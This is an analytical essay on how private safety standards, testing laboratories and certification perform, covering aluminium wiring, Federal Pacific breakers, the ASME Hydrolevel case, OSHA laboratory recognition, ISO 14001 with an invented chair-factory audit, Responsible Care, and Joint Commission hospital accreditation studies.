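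Most outlets hold a wire in place under a screw. The aluminium wire used before about 1972 slowly deformed under that pressure, which could loosen the joint. A poor joint resists the current, so it heats up whenever current flows, and the damage accumulates. *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), a guide from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), says that failing connections seldom give easily detected warning signs. A connection could therefore be sound when a laboratory tested it and become dangerous some years later, without anyone having a reason to unscrew the cover plate and check.

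Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the testing laboratory that fire insurers set up in the 1890s, learned of the problem from reports of failures in homes. It revised its tests for outlets and switches and recommended that electricians connect aluminium wire only to devices labelled "CO/ALR", which had passed the new tests. These devices had brass screws and a restraint to hold the wire. Wire manufacturers also changed their alloys around 1972. The CO/ALR label was in use by 1974, when National Bureau of Standards staff took two labelled receptacles from UL to make their own measurements.

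Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) through a 1972 act, and aluminium wiring was among the agency's first big problems. The CPSC held four days of hearings in March and April 1974, after what CPSC (1974) described as numerous reports of home fires. Ten days after the last hearing, two people died in a house fire in Hampton Bays, New York, which fire officials blamed on an overheated aluminium connection at a wall outlet. The CPSC later sued 26 manufacturers, asking a federal court to declare the wiring imminently hazardous and to order repairs in as many as two million homes.

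A survey for the agency found that homes built before 1972 with aluminium wiring were 55 times more likely than copper-wired homes to have at least one outlet connection in a "fire hazard condition". This meant that the screws on the cover plate had reached 149°C, the outlet gave off sparks, or material around it had charred. The figure refers to dangerous connections, though it is often quoted as if it referred to fires. The survey examined only outlets, not splices and junction boxes, where aluminium joints also fail.

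UL's revised test did not solve the problem in homes that already had the old wire. In laboratory tests simulating normal use, CO/ALR devices failed with aluminium wire typical of existing homes. The CPSC calls them "at best, an incomplete repair". When rewiring in copper is impractical, it prefers a crimped connector that has been used in homes for more than 25 years. It ranks a newer connector lower, despite good initial results, because nobody yet knows how it will perform over decades.

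UL, the private tester, acted on aluminium wiring before the government did. UL and the manufacturers were already changing the products when the CPSC held its hearings. But UL was responding to failures in people's houses, and by then more than a million houses had the wiring.

### Labels obtained by deception

Federal Pacific Electric appears to have cheated on tests of its Stab-Lok circuit breakers, so a better test would not have helped. UL's calibration tests check that a breaker carries its rated current and that it shuts off, or "trips", within set times when a circuit is overloaded. Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, acquired Federal Pacific in 1979. In June 1980, Reliance told the CPSC that many of the breakers did not fully comply with UL's requirements.

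In a July press release, Federal Pacific's new owner, Reliance Electric (1980), said that Federal Pacific had apparently obtained the UL labels for most of its breakers through improper practices. Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018) quotes a 1982 securities filing in which Reliance used the words "deceptive and improper practices". A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud by claiming that its breakers met the UL standard. An engineering report, *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2007), takes that finding as a sign that the company cheated on the tests. UL's label was supposed to be based on factory inspections as well as tests of laboratory samples, yet it was Reliance that reported the problem to the government.

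The CPSC's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's requirements, but the agency closed its investigation after two years (CPSC 1983). Reliance argued that the breakers would trip at most levels of overload, and that at the other levels the current was too weak to heat household wiring dangerously. The agency had too little data to accept or refute this. Gathering enough would have cost several million dollars, and its annual budget was $34 million. In 2011 the agency added a note to its 1983 announcement, asking readers to interpret it carefully because the case had been closed without a decision on whether the breakers were safe.

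The regulator knew it would need millions of dollars' worth of testing to establish whether a product that failed the UL test would cause a house fire, and it could not afford that testing. A private standard can define a pass mark without establishing how dangerous it is to fall below it.

### Hydrolevel and the power to interpret a code

A standards body can also harm a product that may be sound. ASME's boiler code, which most states had adopted, required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

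According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, McDonnell & Miller vice president John James was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and colleagues then met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive vice president of the boiler insurer Hartford. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer.

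ASME's staff followed the usual procedure and passed the letter to the subcommittee chairman, Hardin, so he wrote the reply to his own question. By treating it as an "unofficial communication", he avoided having to show it to the full subcommittee. ASME sent the reply in April 1971 on its own stationery, signed by a staff member. It in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that the device failed the code. Hydrolevel complained to ASME, but customers still resisted its product even after ASME replied. James's part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

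Hydrolevel sued and eventually sold everything it owned, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value. The company that owned McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The initial judgment was more than $7 million, which an appeals court found excessive.

In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's antitrust liability. It held that a standards body is liable when its agents violate antitrust law with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders would reasonably believe they speak for the organisation. ASME was liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The majority called ASME "in reality an extra-governmental agency" and reasoned that if a society were liable only for acts it had approved, it could protect itself by knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. The Court did not rule on good-faith interpretations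 reasonably based on safety.

Justice Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that ASME, which received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, might stop answering them. Instead, ASME began publishing its written interpretations, some of which needed technical corrections when reviewed. Although the lawsuit was about competition, this change probably improved the engineering as well.

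### A rival laboratory takes the government to court

Federal law had meanwhile made UL more powerful. In 1970 Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect people at work. OSHA accepted electrical equipment if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved it, and gave UL and Factory Mutual, a research company serving industrial insurers, as examples. It did not say how any other laboratory could qualify. OSHA (1988) counted 23 provisions in its rules that named the two laboratories, 13 of which mentioned no others. For instance, fire extinguishers on vehicles carrying explosives had to be approved by UL or Factory Mutual.

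Leonard Frier, a self-taught engineer in Baltimore, wanted his company, MET Laboratories, to certify products too. OSHA published a procedure for approving laboratories in 1973 but never used it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, complained in 1976 and 1977, and OSHA promised a solution within months. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a history sympathetic to MET, recounts the three lawsuits that followed.

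MET first sued OSHA in 1982. OSHA settled the next year, promising to remove the two names and create a workable procedure, and later admitted in a regulatory analysis that it had set up a "duopoly". It then missed its deadline. When MET sued again in 1987, the government's lawyer told Judge Joseph Young that OSHA had to deal with issues "a little more important than protecting some competitive interest". Young gave the agency 120 days.

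OSHA issued the new rule on 12 April 1988. To be recognised, a laboratory had to be able to do the tests, control the use of its label (including by inspecting factories), be independent of the manufacturers, and have an appeals procedure. OSHA would review the laboratory and invite public comment before deciding. In ISO's terms, the government had become an accreditation body, checking certifiers rather than products. OSHA recognised MET on 16 May 1989. Among other conditions, MET could not accept a certificate for a manufacturer's quality system in place of factory inspections.

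OSHA recognised UL and Factory Mutual for five years without requiring them to meet the same requirements as other laboratories. As that period ended, OSHA said it might extend the arrangement indefinitely, and MET sued a third time. In February 1995 the court ordered OSHA to finish reviewing the two laboratories promptly. The agency's lead auditor had already reported that some UL programmes, in which manufacturers did some of the testing themselves, appeared to go beyond what the rules allowed. A month after the order, OSHA interpreted the rules more broadly, in a way that could allow the programmes. Nobody had shown that they endangered anyone. But UL still held at least 80% of the market for listing electrical appliances, and the government could hardly shut it down.

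Surprisingly little of this history concerned dangerous products. OSHA said that removing the two laboratories' names implied no judgement on their performance. Public oversight grew because a competitor wanted to enter the market, and the immediate benefits were lower prices and shorter waits for manufacturers. Competition also worsens the conflict of interest that arises when manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their products, so government checks are more necessary now than when UL had almost no competitors.

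OSHA has used its powers at least occasionally. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports that the agency stopped recognising Applied Research Laboratories. Gaulin's *OSHA Deletes 16 Recognized Test Standards from the NRTL Program* reports that it more recently removed standards that their own authors had withdrawn. In its 1988 rule, OSHA only raised the possibility of buying or collecting approved products and checking them against the standards, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a laboratory's approvals were any good.

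### Are private standards weaker?

Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, tested the common assumption that standards written with industry are laxer than the government's. He compared four private standards, each with a federal standard for roughly the same hazard. The private standard predated the federal one in all four pairs. Cheit had too little data for a full cost-benefit analysis, so he counted a standard as reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and not greatly outweighed by its costs.

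| Hazard | Private standard | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on aircraft | National Fire Protection Association (NFPA): too strict | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict |
| Woodstoves | UL: reasonable | CPSC: too strict |
| Gas space heaters | American Gas Association (AGA): reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |
| Explosions in grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |

The NFPA's aircraft standard required even more than the government's, including more extinguishers and crew training. Its committee never openly discussed costs. Airlines tended to send safety engineers rather than accountants to such committees, and the pilots' union had a seat. The NFPA had begun addressing aircraft extinguishers almost thirty years before the federal agency adopted a formal standard.

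By the 1920s, fire engineers and insurers had recognised that dust in grain elevators could explode. But the NFPA committee would not write a strict rule on sweeping up dust, because it would have told elevator operators how to run their businesses. OSHA took up the matter after a series of disastrous explosions in 1977, and needed almost ten years to produce its standard.

The space heaters show why a private committee may reject a cheap and effective device. They had no flue and could poison people with carbon monoxide in a badly ventilated room. A sensor already in use in Europe would shut the heater off when oxygen ran low. From 1971 the committee declined to require it, saying that it had no track record in America. Cheit found this explanation reasonable at first but "a lame excuse" eight years later. Manufacturers feared that if a sensor failed, the victim's family would sue them,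 whereas without one the courts would probably blame the user. A trade association also argued that requiring a device made by a single European company would raise antitrust problems, though Cheit thinks the industry exaggerated such worries. The CPSC made the sensor compulsory, the private standard then required it too, and the agency eventually withdrew its own rule as unnecessary.

Cheit's interviews also help to explain failures like that of aluminium wiring. UL and the AGA generally assumed that people would install a product by the code and follow the instructions. Dangers that build up slowly were also hard to test for, because a laboratory needs tests that are cheap, repeatable and easy to defend. Lint can take six to eight months to clog a gas heater, and creosote, a flammable tar, gathers in a chimney over many fires. It was impractical for UL to make a manufacturer wait that long.

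The laboratories also heard little about what happened after a sale. UL had a clipping service for newspaper stories about injuries. The AGA relied on voluntary reports from gas companies, and in 1985 it forwarded only one to a committee that wrote standards. Companies kept quiet about injuries for fear of lawsuits. The CPSC collected data from hospital emergency rooms every day and investigated hundreds of accidents a year. But its staff knew much less than UL's about how the products worked, and the agency took two years just to decide whether to grant a petition on woodstoves.

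Cheit's four cases undermine the assumption that private standards are always weaker than public ones. They also suggest that it is sensible for engineers to write the tests and for a public agency to tell them who is getting hurt. But four cases cannot establish how often private standards are too weak, especially since Cheit chose hazards that both private and public bodies had regulated.

### Lithium-ion batteries

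Hoverboards, the self-balancing scooters that became a popular Christmas present in 2015, reached shops before anyone had written a safety standard for the whole device. Their lithium-ion batteries began catching fire that winter. In early 2016 UL published UL 2272, a standard for hoverboards' electrical systems. That February the CPSC wrote to manufacturers and sellers that it would regard boards that did not meet the standard as defective. The letter gave a private standard only weeks old much of the force of a federal rule, although the agency had not gone through federal rulemaking.

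The safety standard for e-bikes came about three years before the law. UL published UL 2849, which covers an e-bike's motor, battery and charger as a system, in 2020. Shops could still sell uncertified bikes, and delivery workers in New York City bought many of the cheaper ones and charged them in apartments. As fatal fires mounted, the city passed Local Law 39 of 2023. Starting that September, the law banned the sale, lease or rental of e-bikes not certified to UL 2849 and set similar requirements for powered scooters and for batteries sold separately. New York State passed its own battery law in 2024, and California began requiring certification in 2026.

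A new e-bike's certification holds only if the owner keeps using the battery and charger that the laboratory tested together. A companion New York City law addressed part of this problem by banning the sale of batteries rebuilt from used cells.

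## Certification moves from products to management systems, 1987–2007

A laboratory certifying an e-bike has to test the motor, battery and charger. Management system certification, which spread through industry during the 1990s, does not require auditors to test a product. They examine how an organisation assigns responsibilities, keeps records and responds when something goes wrong. OSHA had already refused to treat the two kinds of certification as equivalent when it set its conditions for MET Laboratories.

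In 1987 ISO published ISO 9001, which drew on an earlier British standard and is now the quality standard that companies certify to most often. Large buyers had been sending their own inspectors to suppliers, so a supplier with twenty customers might host twenty inspections. One audit by an outside certifier could replace many of them. ISO 9001 requires a company to control its documents, calibrate its measuring instruments, separate faulty goods from sound ones, audit itself and correct the causes of faults. It leaves the level of quality to the company, its customers and the law, so it can apply to a foundry or a law firm.

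ISO applied the same idea to the environment in October 1996 with ISO 14001. To be certified, a site must review its environmental practices, adopt and carry out a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way of correcting problems (Potoski and Prakash, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, 2005). ISO also published guidance on measuring environmental performance, but certified sites don't have to use it. By 2000, ISO 14001 was the dominant standard of its kind worldwide (Pacific Institute, *Managing a Better Environment*, 2000). More than 36,000 sites held certificates in 2001, though only 1,645 of them were in the United States.

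ISO 14001 requires a company to identify its own hazards and, unlike the boiler code, neither names specific hazards nor sets limits on them. It came about 25 years after Congress passed the main American laws on air and water pollution, so it can hardly count as a private rule that anticipated the law.

Setting up an ISO 14001 system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site, and an Environmental Protection Agency official put the figure for large facilities at about $1 million. Companies sought certification partly because customers such as Ford required it of suppliers, and partly for the reputation. One plant manager told Potoski and Prakash that the site flew an ISO 14001 flag. A Wisconsin regulator called the standard the best of its type but said very few regulators would give a certified site "an auto pass".

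### One audit cycle, with an invented factory

Suppose a factory with 60 workers makes wooden chairs and wants a certificate to ISO 14001. It makes 10,000 chairs a year, and the lacquer on each gives off 4 kilograms of solvent vapour, for a total of 40 tonnes. Its permit allows 60 tonnes. The steps below follow the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certifiers of management systems.

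The company and the certifier first agree on a scope statement, which lists the sites, products and activities the certificate covers. In this case, it is "manufacture of wooden chairs at Mill Road". The company leaves out its workshop across town, which strips old chairs with a more toxic solvent. It may do this as long as it doesn't suggest that the certificate covers both sites. A customer who sees only the logo on the company's website won't know that the workshop is excluded.

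The initial audit has two stages. In the first, an auditor reads the factory's environmental policy, its list of the ways it affects the environment, the laws that apply to it, its targets, and the results of its internal audits. The auditor is checking whether the system is complete enough to be worth a full audit.

In the second stage, two auditors spend a couple of days at Mill Road. They can't read every record or interview everyone, so they take samples. They check eight workers' training records, ask a sprayer what happens to empty solvent drums, and compare the answer with the written procedure. They look at the monthly solvent figures and ask how the staff arrived at them. They don't have to measure the vapour in the flue themselves.

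The auditors find that the scale for weighing solvent drums is overdue for calibration and that two of the eight training records are missing. Each fault is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement of the standard. Both are minor because neither casts doubt on whether the system as a whole works. If nobody had been comparing emissions with the permit, the auditors would probably have recorded a major nonconformity.

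The factory must find the cause of each nonconformity, correct the fault and take steps to stop it happening again. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the factory has dealt with any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for dealing with a minor one. The auditors may not act as consultants by designing the remedy. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the factory.

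The certificate lasts three years. At least once each calendar year, the certifier returns for a surveillance audit, which is shorter and covers only part of the system. It does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. If the factory fails to maintain the system, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

If the certifier has chosen to be accredited, assessors from the accreditation body visit its office, read some of its client files and watch some of its audits. They may never read the chair factory's file or watch its audit.

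The factory aimed to use 1% less solvent per chair each year. It has met that target for three years, and each chair now gives off about 3.88 kilograms. But sales have been good, and the factory now makes 13,000 chairs instead of 10,000. Its total emissions have risen from 40 tonnes to about 50, so the neighbours are breathing about a quarter more solvent, though the factory is still within its permit.

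The auditors see a measurable target, monthly records, three years of success and no breach of the law. Nobody has lied or cut corners, and the auditors have no nonconformity to report. A conscientious auditor might ask whether the factory could do better, since ISO 14001 requires a commitment to continual improvement, but the standard sets no rate of improvement. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the later standard for AI, the organisation also sets its own objectives.

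### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry built a similar programme seven years before ISO 14001. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

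Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The code on pollution called for continuing reductions in waste but did not say how large they should be. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet it by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies also had to assess the risks of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and talk to the local community, but Coglianese and Nash note in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) that the programme required no particular safety technology or level of performance. They discuss it alongside a section of the federal Clean Air Act that also makes chemical plants plan for accidents, so governments use this style of rule too.

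Responsible Care had no outside auditors in its first decade. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because of antitrust law. Competitors who agree to punish another company can be taken to court, as ASME was over its boiler code.

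King and Lenox asked whether members polluted less as a result. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, the EPA's register of toxic emissions reported by factories since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the EPA's thresholds for reporting spills. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far above or below that estimate it was.

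Members initially polluted more than non-members, both because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because their plants emitted more than comparable plants in those branches. They were also larger and better known. From 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

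King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that controls for each company's fixed characteristics, and the difference was no longer significant. This test had little data to draw on because few companies joined or left after 1990. They therefore warn against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, though they found no evidence in any version of the analysis that it made them better.

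The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But the acceleration after 1990 came mostly from companies outside Responsible Care, whose yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention to the companies that had stayed out. Another, more favourable to members, is that they reported their emissions more carefully from the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

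These findings seem to have stung the industry, which replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. According to a federal report cited by King in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the research contributed directly to improving the programme. However, the trade association had been moving towards outside checks before the study came out, and some of its leaders had already admitted that results were disappointing.

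### Plants with outside auditors

Responsible Care in those years was a management code without certification, so its failure does not show whether certification works. ISO 14001 is a better test because the studies look at sites that had an outside audit. ISO strongly encourages these audits, though a company can also declare its own conformity.

Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and measured how much time each spent in violation of government rules. Certified facilities spent less time in violation than they would have without certification. The result held after allowing for each facility's past record and for the possibility that law-abiding facilities were more likely to seek certification. In a companion paper published the same year, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than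 uncertified ones.

They suggest two reasons, though they have no direct evidence for either. Some companies break environmental rules deliberately, and a visit from an outside auditor makes that harder. Others don't know what the rules are, or have nobody in charge of following them, and a management system forces someone to find out. The second reason fits what an audit does, since someone at the chair factory had to list the laws that applied to it and might well have discovered one that nobody there had heard of.

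However, compliance with the law is a narrow measure of success. A certificate can help a company obey a pollution limit that a legislature has set, but where there is no limit, the company could do serious harm and still have a perfect compliance record.

ISO 9001 has a much stronger record on business results. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. People had worried that standardisation would be bad for workers, but it apparently did not hurt pay or employment.

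Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Serious accidents cost the most, so the total should have fallen too if certification had prevented many of them. The growth figures also have more than one possible explanation. A certificate can bring in orders because large customers require it, even if the product is no better. Companies that expect to expand also have more reason to pay for certification, and matching companies on past records can only partly correct for this.

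### Why the studies disagree

Comparisons of certified and uncertified companies can be biased by which companies choose to apply. In the chemical industry, applicants were disproportionately large, visible and dirty companies, which had the most to gain from a better image and from being able to show, after an accident, that they had followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as one of three related problems. Poor performers may join to shield themselves from criticism, members may do less than they promised, and companies outside may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it. With ISO 14001 the bias could easily run the other way, since a well-run company can get the certificate more cheaply.

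The studies also lump different things together. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) reports that the vast majority of sites that adopt such a system, or parts of one, never have an outsider certify it. It lists about as many discouraging studies as encouraging ones. Some studies measure emissions and others count violations, which a company can reduce without reducing its emissions.

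Government oversight is the most useful explanation for whether companies follow through on self-regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when a promise to self-regulate changes how a plant operates. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors.

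But they were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment. A plausible explanation for both findings is that managers who sign up under threat mainly want the threat to go away, whereas those who volunteer may believe in what they are doing, and regular inspection then helps to keep them honest. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. This makes self-regulation a less promising way to reform the worst companies, particularly as the dirtier chemical companies were the most inclined to join. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

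Nuclear power offers a contrasting case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, considered the programme highly successful and called the regulator its "gorilla in the closet". The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because nuclear power involved fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them, but plant managers who ignored the institute knew it might report them to the regulator.

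Conditions were usually much looser for other industries. Between 1996 and 1998, American regulators inspected fewer than 1% of 122,226 large regulated facilities for all three of the main types of pollution. For many sites, a yearly ISO audit was therefore more frequent than a comprehensive government inspection, which is a fair argument for ISO audits. But such infrequent inspections also meant that many certified companies operated without the close surveillance that, on Short and Toffel's evidence, makes companies more likely to keep their promises.

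*Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that whether ISO 14001 reduced pollution depended on how strict a country's own regulations were. The same certificate can therefore be a sign of lower pollution in one country but not in another.

### The defence of routine

Defenders of management system standards argue that most failures are ordinary: an instrument drifts out of calibration, a new employee misses a training session, or a permit lapses because the person who used to renew it has left. Such faults recur until someone writes them down and asks why they happened. If the overdue scale at the chair factory reads low, for example, the factory's solvent figures are wrong, and without the audit the error might have continued for years, even though correcting it costs very little. Defenders do not usually claim that an auditor will spot a disaster in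 the making.

Certifiers and their supporters also cite some figures. Quality Digest's *Why Management System Standards Add Value, Part 2* (2011) relies on a 2008 Harvard study, apparently an earlier version of Levine and Toffel's work, and emphasises corporate survival and sales. A result for a workplace safety standard is more relevant. In *Prioritizing people*, a report by BSI, which sells certification, Toffel describes matching workplaces that obtained a certificate with similar ones that did not, and following both for several years before and after. Cases of injury and illness fell 20% at the certified workplaces.

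That is a considerably better safety result than ISO 9001 produced, probably because ISO 9001 focuses a company on its customers, while a safety standard focuses it on injuries. Managers who count injuries, look for their causes and report to an auditor every year can learn from them, because even a fairly safe workplace has enough injuries to show a pattern. The method works less well for a hazard that nobody has listed or that has not yet caused any incidents.

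Certification's effect on catastrophes is also much harder to study. King and Lenox measured toxic emissions rather than accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about how well a company performs. The other studies also tracked frequent events, such as violations and injuries. None of these studies can show whether certification makes a catastrophe less likely, even though Responsible Care began as a response to one, the Bhopal disaster.

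Even on emissions, researchers could check the industry's promises only because a federal law required factories to publish figures. King and Lenox thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. They suggested that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who can examine a company and impose penalties. An ISO auditor is an outsider and can withhold a certificate, but sees only a sample of the records.

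## Researchers test whether hospital accreditation protects patients, 2004–2026

Hospitals provide better evidence about private inspection than factories do, because some of them get a second, independent inspection within weeks of the first, and the government knows which of their older patients die. In 2002 the Joint Commission accredited 82% of the hospitals in Medicare, which paid those hospitals about $98 billion for inpatient care.

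Two members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes, how well the Commission's surveys found hospitals that broke Medicare's rules. GAO's reply, *Medicare* (2004), used results from 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had surveyed again in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The state inspectors found 241 serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals. The Commission's surveyors had missed 167 of the deficiencies (69%) and 123 of the hospitals (78%).

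A serious deficiency here means failing one of Medicare's conditions of participation, which are broad requirements on matters such as nursing, infection control and the state of the building. There were 23 conditions at the time, and accreditation could satisfy all but one.

### Inspecting the same hospital twice

The second inspection is called a validation survey. After the accreditor finishes its regular survey, usually every three years, the state agency has 60 days to carry out a full survey. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), the state's surveyors do not know what the accreditor found. Federal staff then compare the two sets of findings. They conclude that the accreditor missed a serious deficiency if it was probably there during the accreditor's visit and the accreditor recorded nothing comparable. This could include a fire alarm that nobody had tested for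 two years, but not a sprinkler that broke after the visit.

When the state finds a serious deficiency, CMS also removes the hospital's deemed status and puts the hospital under state supervision until it complies.

More than half of the missed deficiencies concerned the building. State inspectors found 107 serious failures of this type, most of which involve fire safety, and the Commission missed 87 of them. At one Alabama hospital, several exits had no emergency lighting, and nobody had inspected the fire alarm or extinguishers that year. A likely reason for the misses, according to GAO, is that since 1995 the Commission had let hospitals assess their own compliance with the fire code and write their own plans for correcting faults. The Commission approved these plans, and if a hospital was keeping to its plan, surveyors did not record the faults that remained. State agencies generally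 surveyed fire safety separately.

The Commission did somewhat better on patient care but still missed 80 of 134 deficiencies. At a Texas hospital, it missed a failure in nursing services that included problems with preparing and giving drugs.

The Joint Commission called the findings misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that "the most important fact" was that the hospitals met 98% of Medicare's requirements. The same data support his figure, since state inspectors checked about 11,000 conditions across the 500 hospitals and found 241 failures, or roughly 2%. But the figure measures the hospitals' compliance and is weak evidence of how well the Commission inspects them. An accreditor that passed every hospital without inspecting any would also have agreed with the states on 98% of the conditions.

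The Commission's other objections were stronger. The Commission might find a fault that the hospital then corrected before the state's visit, and the study would not count it. State surveyors might also interpret a condition differently, and the Commission used a newer edition of the fire code for part of the period. CMS said it had allowed for the different editions. GAO also acknowledged that it had looked only at deficiencies that the states found and the Commission did not, so the study cannot show how many problems the Commission found and the states missed.

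State inspections are also an inconsistent benchmark. California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their surveys, while Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10% and Louisiana found none. It seems unlikely that Louisiana's hospitals were that much better than California's. If some states overlooked problems, the true number of deficiencies was higher than 241, and the Commission may have missed some of the additional ones too.

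### A misleading measure

CMS summarises these results in a "rate of disparity", the share of sampled hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency. A rate of 20% or more triggered a review of the accreditor. A CMS official told GAO that the threshold had no empirical basis and reflected what CMS thought Congress would accept.

The measure is flawed because its denominator includes hospitals with nothing wrong. Suppose the states survey 200 hospitals and find serious deficiencies in 100, and the accreditor had found 30 of those. The rate is (100 − 30)/200, or 35%, well over the limit. If the states instead find problems in only 50 hospitals and the accreditor had found 15, it has still caught 30% of the bad hospitals, but its rate is (50 − 15)/200, or just under 18%, and it passes. In another of GAO's examples, an accreditor misses all 14 bad hospitals in a sample of 79 and still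 passes.

Showing the share of bad hospitals missed alongside the official rate therefore makes the later figures easier to interpret. The table covers only the Joint Commission, and the percentages in the fifth column are calculated from the counts.

| Fiscal years | Hospitals surveyed again | With serious deficiencies, according to the state | Missed by the Commission | Share of these missed | Rate of disparity |
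|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 78% | 25% |
| 2019 | 88 | 43 | 37 | 86% | 42% |
| 2020 (to 4 March) | 26 | 11 | 10 | 91% | 38% |

For all hospital accreditors together, CMS reports a rate of 42% in 2019 and 45% in the shortened 2020 sample. Accreditation looks much worse than in 2002 mostly because state inspectors were finding serious deficiencies in about half of the hospitals by 2019, compared with 31% earlier. If the Commission had missed 78% of those hospitals, as it did before, its 2019 rate would still have been about 38%.

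CMS's counting rule is also harsh. If an accreditor matches four of a hospital's five serious deficiencies, CMS still counts the whole survey as a miss. In 2020 the Commission had a disparity rate of 100% at psychiatric hospitals, although it had made some comparable findings at all five hospitals in the sample. CMS warns that a high rate does not necessarily mean that an accreditor is doing badly.

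Even with these allowances, there is no sign of improvement in nearly twenty years. Fire safety cannot explain the whole problem either, because in 2019 the Commission's disparity rate was higher for health and safety conditions (31%) than for buildings (23%).

The Commission's rate was above 20% in each of the three years that GAO studied, which would have put any other accreditor's approval under review. But Congress had written the Commission's status into the Medicare law, so CMS could only make recommendations and negotiate. After the 2002 results, CMS made five recommendations on fire safety, including one that hospitals use qualified people such as fire marshals and architects for their self-assessments. The Commission rejected that one, saying its more general requirement was enough. According to GAO, a 2008 law (Public Law 110-275) ended the Commission's special status, and it has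 since had to apply for approval like its competitors.

### Deaths while the inspectors are in the building

A missed deficiency matters mainly if it harms someone. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) asked whether fewer patients die when inspectors are present. The Commission had planned to stop announcing its visits from 2006, so hospitals could no longer prepare for a known date. The researchers used almost 2,000 surveys from 2008 to 2012 to compare patients admitted during the survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, according to HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections*.

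According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was about 1.5% lower in relative terms, or roughly one fewer death per 1,000 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. The adjusted relative reduction there was 5.9%, or nearly four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, but the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 7.4 fewer deaths per 1,000, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice as large.

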